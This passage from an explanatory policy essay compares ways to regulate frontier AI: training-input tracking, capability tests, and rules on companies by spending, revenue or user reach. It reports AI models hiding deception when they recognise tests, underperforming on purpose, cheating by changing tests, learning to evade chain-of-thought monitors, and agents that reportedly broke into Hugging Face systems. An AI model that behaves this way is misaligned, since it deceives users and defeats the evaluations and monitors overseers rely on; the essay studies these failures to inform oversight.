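probability of choosing A over B = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here a and b are the scores of the two objects. An agent would choose an object with a score of 2 over one with a score of 1 about 73 per cent of the time. The researchers also found a rule for how the scores change during training, and used it to predict the choices of agents whose sequence of goals they had not used to derive it.

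Input tracking would need results like this, because the prediction uses only information about training, not tests of the finished agent. But the agents were tiny, and the researchers chose which goals to train them on and which choices to measure. The programme's proponents acknowledge that nobody has directly shown the two crucial steps in language models: predicting a model's values from its training alone, and extending the prediction to new kinds of training. A score for every object may also be a poor way to model a chatbot, which might be honest about medicine but flattering about poetry.

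UK AISI also asks what minimum a developer should log during training so that someone could later detect whether the model had begun to pursue its own objectives. Its research agenda lists this among the questions on which UK AISI knows of no earlier work, so a regulator who wanted to require such a log could not yet learn from the research what it should contain.

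## The view that rules should judge the model or its developer

If nobody can yet predict a model's behaviour from its training log, regulators might do better to base their rules on the model itself or on its developer. One proposal is to test each model and set its developer's duties by what the model can do. Another is to regulate the companies that build the most advanced models, regardless of the inputs used to train any particular model.

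### Measuring capability directly

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards. For example, a developer might decide to restrict access to a model and guard it against theft once the model can help a beginner make a biological weapon. Tests determine whether a model has crossed the threshold, regardless of how much computing went into training it.

OpenAI uses two such levels, High and Critical, in its own safety rules. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's assessment of two models it released in November 2026. OpenAI judged that both had reached Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but that only GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High for AI self-improvement. A compute total is a single number, so it could not have shown that the two models were at the same level in cybersecurity but at different levels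 in AI self-improvement.

Direct tests would also help in several cases where a compute count misleads. A small model distilled from a large one may fall far below the European threshold, but testers would treat it as dangerous if they found that it could plan a cyberattack. A large model might do badly on biology tests if its developer had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, and officials could then drop the duties that concern biological weapons and keep the rest.

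In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety rules based on capability. The EU AI Act already defines high-impact models by their capabilities, and presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, US officials are judging individual models without a published standard, and outsiders can't check which ability or test result led to a refusal.

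### What tests leave open

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue against basing a law's coverage on a model's dangerous properties. Researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Such properties may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. A developer can test checkpoints, but a few more weeks of training may make the results outdated.

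They also worry that if a company's legal duties begin when it discovers that its model can deceive people, the company has a reason not to test for this. A law could make tests compulsory, but it would then need some other way to decide which models to test, and defenders of compute thresholds use the FLOP count for that purpose.

Testers can also miss failures that appear only in real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and better monitoring.

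Task length can explain part of this. Suppose a model takes an unwanted action on average once in every 10,000 steps. A developer who ran a 20-step test 100 times would have about an 82 per cent chance of seeing no unwanted actions. On a real task of 5,000 steps, the model would have about a 39 per cent chance of taking at least one.

Even when testers find the behaviour, they have to decide how to score it. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, estimates a model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. A law with a 40-hour threshold could have covered or exempted the model, depending on the scoring rule.

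A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and OpenAI reported that signs of this awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. Their later work describes a broader pattern that OpenAI calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone might score or oversee it, beyond anything in the task itself. Such reasoning increased in alignment tests, capability tests and games. According to the assessment Zvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

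OpenAI points out that metagaming does no harm in itself, and a model that recognises a test may behave just as it would elsewhere. But if recognition does change the model's behaviour, the test results can be badly wrong. Suppose a model deceives users in 10 per cent of real conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60 per cent of tests, testers will measure a deception rate of 4 per cent. If its successor deceives real users just as often but recognises 95 per cent of tests, they will measure 0.5 per cent.

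Capability tests have a similar weakness, but only when a model fails. If a model solves a hard problem without cheating, and the problem was not in its training data, it clearly has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have used it badly, or it may have failed on purpose. In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety arguments for a hypothetical model whose developers could not rule out deliberate underperformance. A capability threshold therefore works better for adding duties after a high score than for lifting them after a low one.

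The California report also warned about relying on tests. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that AI still lacked a rigorous science of evaluation. Regulators who switched from tracking inputs to testing models would therefore depend on immature methods, although they would at least be observing the model itself.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law apply to a company based on facts about it, such as its spending on AI research. They compare banks with drug makers. What a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous, so regulators can approve the drug as a product. A failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, so regulators supervise the bank. They think advanced AI is more like banking, because developers keep changing their systems and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them.

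Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and lawmakers could count spending on computing alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. They expect this group to change more slowly than the technology, so lawmakers would need to update the rule less often.

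Some risks don't belong to any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method from a careless company and use it to build a powerful model. An employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. A company might also own two models, one that can act skilfully on its own but can provide little dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker one that can provide more. Each might pass its own safety tests, but someone could do serious harm by using them together.

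A rule about companies also avoids some difficult definitions. Under a compute threshold, lawmakers have to decide whether to count a training run that crashed and restarted, or the computing used by a model that keeps learning after release. If a law requires a report on every new model, they must decide how much a developer can change a model before it counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any system it is training, storing or using. It might also have to disclose major decisions between reports, whether it called the result a new model or an update.

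One objection is that a company could split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms.

One objection to a spending limit is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the leaders. At the optimistic rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, $1 billion would pay for about 14 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, not counting staff or experiments. A company could therefore train one such model and remain far below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they do not have a very good answer for models behind the frontier, but they maintain that the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

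### Revenue and number of users

State law has moved partly in this direction. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and Illinois's SB 315 uses the same figure.

California and New York kept their compute thresholds alongside the revenue test. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of combination a sensible intermediate step, but it keeps the compute threshold's weaknesses. Neither law covers a very rich company whose models all stay below 10²⁶ operations.

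Revenue also differs from research spending. A well-funded company could spend $2 billion on research before it sells anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover that company, but California's duties for large developers would not apply to it.

Compute also helps determine which models companies cover in their own safety documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to frontier models as California defines them and to models with systemic risk under the EU AI Act.

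The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published a proposal to count a model's users. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, the proposal, led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy, defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example through a chatbot or an image generator. Providers would report monthly figures to the EU's AI Office, though providers with a few thousand users would be exempt. A model that reaches millions could face extra oversight.

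Röttger and Hovy argue that even an unremarkable model can harm society if enough people rely on it. If a model gives a seriously misleading answer in one of every 10,000 conversations, and each user has ten conversations a month, it would give about five such answers a month with 5,000 users and about 50,000 with 50 million.

Reach could complement a compute threshold but not replace it, because nobody can count users before release. The proposal would also bring more providers under the law, and CADE notes that regulators would need expertise in problems such as bias and misinformation.

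### Who has to answer and what the model does

OpenAI's two November models also show that facts about a company are limited evidence about its models. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol have the same developer, with the same revenue and research budget, but the company placed them on different sides of its threshold for AI self-improvement. A regulator who knew only the company's accounts would know whom to question about the models but would have no reason to expect that difference.

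A company's conduct is more informative than its size. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The suit concerned incidents including the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. A court has yet to decide these allegations. If they are true, they give officials good reason to distrust OpenAI's assurances, but a court would still need evidence about a particular model to conclude that it was unsafe.

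Rules that cover the right companies can still be weak. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks, and that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around its own commitments. A company can therefore publish a safety framework and file every required report while its precautions remain inadequate.

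Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what a covered company would have to do. It might only have to publish information, or it might have to appoint a chief risk officer, hire independent auditors or accept constant inspections like those at nuclear plants. They want regulation to help the public and officials learn about risks that nobody yet understands well. Their proposal is compatible with using training records, since an inspector inside a covered company could ask for them along with test results.

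### Using training evidence where tests can mislead

Defenders of input tracking can point to the weaknesses of tests. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is deceptive and hides it during tests. An honest model would always pass her tests, and a deceptive one would pass 99 per cent of the time. After the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive is still about 9.9 per cent. More tests of the same kind would help very little, but she might learn more from finding out whether the model's training had rewarded deception.

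Safety engineers use safety cases to combine different kinds of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument that a system is safe enough for use in a particular setting. Industries in which accidents can kill people have long used such arguments.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. The company called full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

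The guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* cover both tests and choices of method. Under these guidelines, developers should clean the training tasks, avoid rewarding models that cheat, track how often a model recognises a test, and set limits that block further progress. They should also keep transcripts of the model's actions in storage that nobody can alter. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover how OpenAI later uses or releases the model.

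A model's chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Developers use automated monitors to look for signs of trouble in this text. In one guideline, OpenAI recommends that the automated graders that score the model during training not see the chain of thought.

A model might write "I can't fix this program, so I'll change the test" and then do so. If a grader reads the reasoning and gives a low score, the model can raise its score either by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it, so training might teach it to cheat silently. If the grader sees only the finished program, leaving out that sentence does not raise the model's score.

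A record that graders never saw the reasoning could therefore support the following argument:

1. No grader saw the model's reasoning during training.
2. Training therefore did not directly reward the model for making its reasoning look innocent.
3. The reasoning is therefore more likely to reveal what the model is trying to do.
4. If a monitor reads the reasoning and finds no plan to deceive anyone, this is some evidence that the model had no such plan.

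A tester could not establish the first step from the finished model, because an honest model and one that had learned to disguise its plans would both produce innocent-looking reasoning. She needs information from the training record to interpret the test.

The argument depends on several assumptions. The record must be accurate and cover all the relevant training. The model must not have learned to disguise its reasoning in some other way, such as by learning from text written by another model or as a side effect of learning to make its answers look good. The model must also need to write down its plan to carry it out, and the monitor must be able to recognise the plan. Even then, an honest chain of thought would help to reveal bad intentions but would not show that the model has good ones.

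Developers have already got the first assumption wrong. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI accidentally gave graders access to the reasoning in some of the reinforcement learning for recent models, and found out only after it built an automated system to check. The review also reports that Anthropic made the same mistake in 8 per cent of training episodes for three models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An honest employee who relied on the intended design could have signed a false statement about any of these models.

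OpenAI also investigated whether the exposure had made its models' reasoning harder to monitor and presented evidence that it had not. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. This is reassuring about the models, but if accidental exposure had no noticeable effect, an auditor learns less from a record that no exposure took place. More exposure, or exposure to harsher graders, might still have an effect.

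Results from GPT-6.2 Astra raise doubts about the other assumptions. OpenAI found that in some tests the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Either the company hid the reasoning from graders throughout training and the model acquired this ability in some other way, or the guideline did not govern the training of one of OpenAI's most important models.

### Letting outsiders inspect the training

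Apollo Research has set out how evidence from training could fit with other evidence about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developers' control over it or its successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence before it continues to build advanced models. The first of them is about training:

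| Claim | Where an assessor could look | How the claim could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion | Training data, reward rules and records of changes | The records are incomplete, or a reward encouraged it indirectly |
| Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it | Evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke it | The model recognises the tests |
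| The model never attempted it during internal use | Logs of its work inside the company | Monitors missed an attempt |
| Developers would detect reasoning about it | Tests of the monitors | The model does not write the reasoning down |

The claims have different weaknesses, so one can partly make up for another. For example, a model that recognises a test cannot change the reward rules its developer used months earlier. But one cause could undermine several claims at once. Training that accidentally rewarded concealment might make the model look better in tests and harder to catch in use.

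To judge an incentive, an assessor would have to look for tasks on which the highest-scoring behaviour differed from what the developer wanted, not just search the reward rules for the word "deceive". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI in which, as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over what users or OpenAI's leaders had asked for.

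Apollo will now try to do this with a team of six, which is to work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, one of them on training incentives. Under the terms Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the team gets selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions in training. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the omissions affect its conclusions.

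Three other organisations have agreed to related work. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

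Critics, including three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, say these terms fall short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. The three researchers think the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide. Zvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is a serious omission for the argument about hidden reasoning, because the first step of that argument is a claim about whether the company did what it meant to do. Apollo may find such failures while examining the training, but only in the material it receives.

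OpenAI does not yet rely on evidence from training alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. OpenAI therefore trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.
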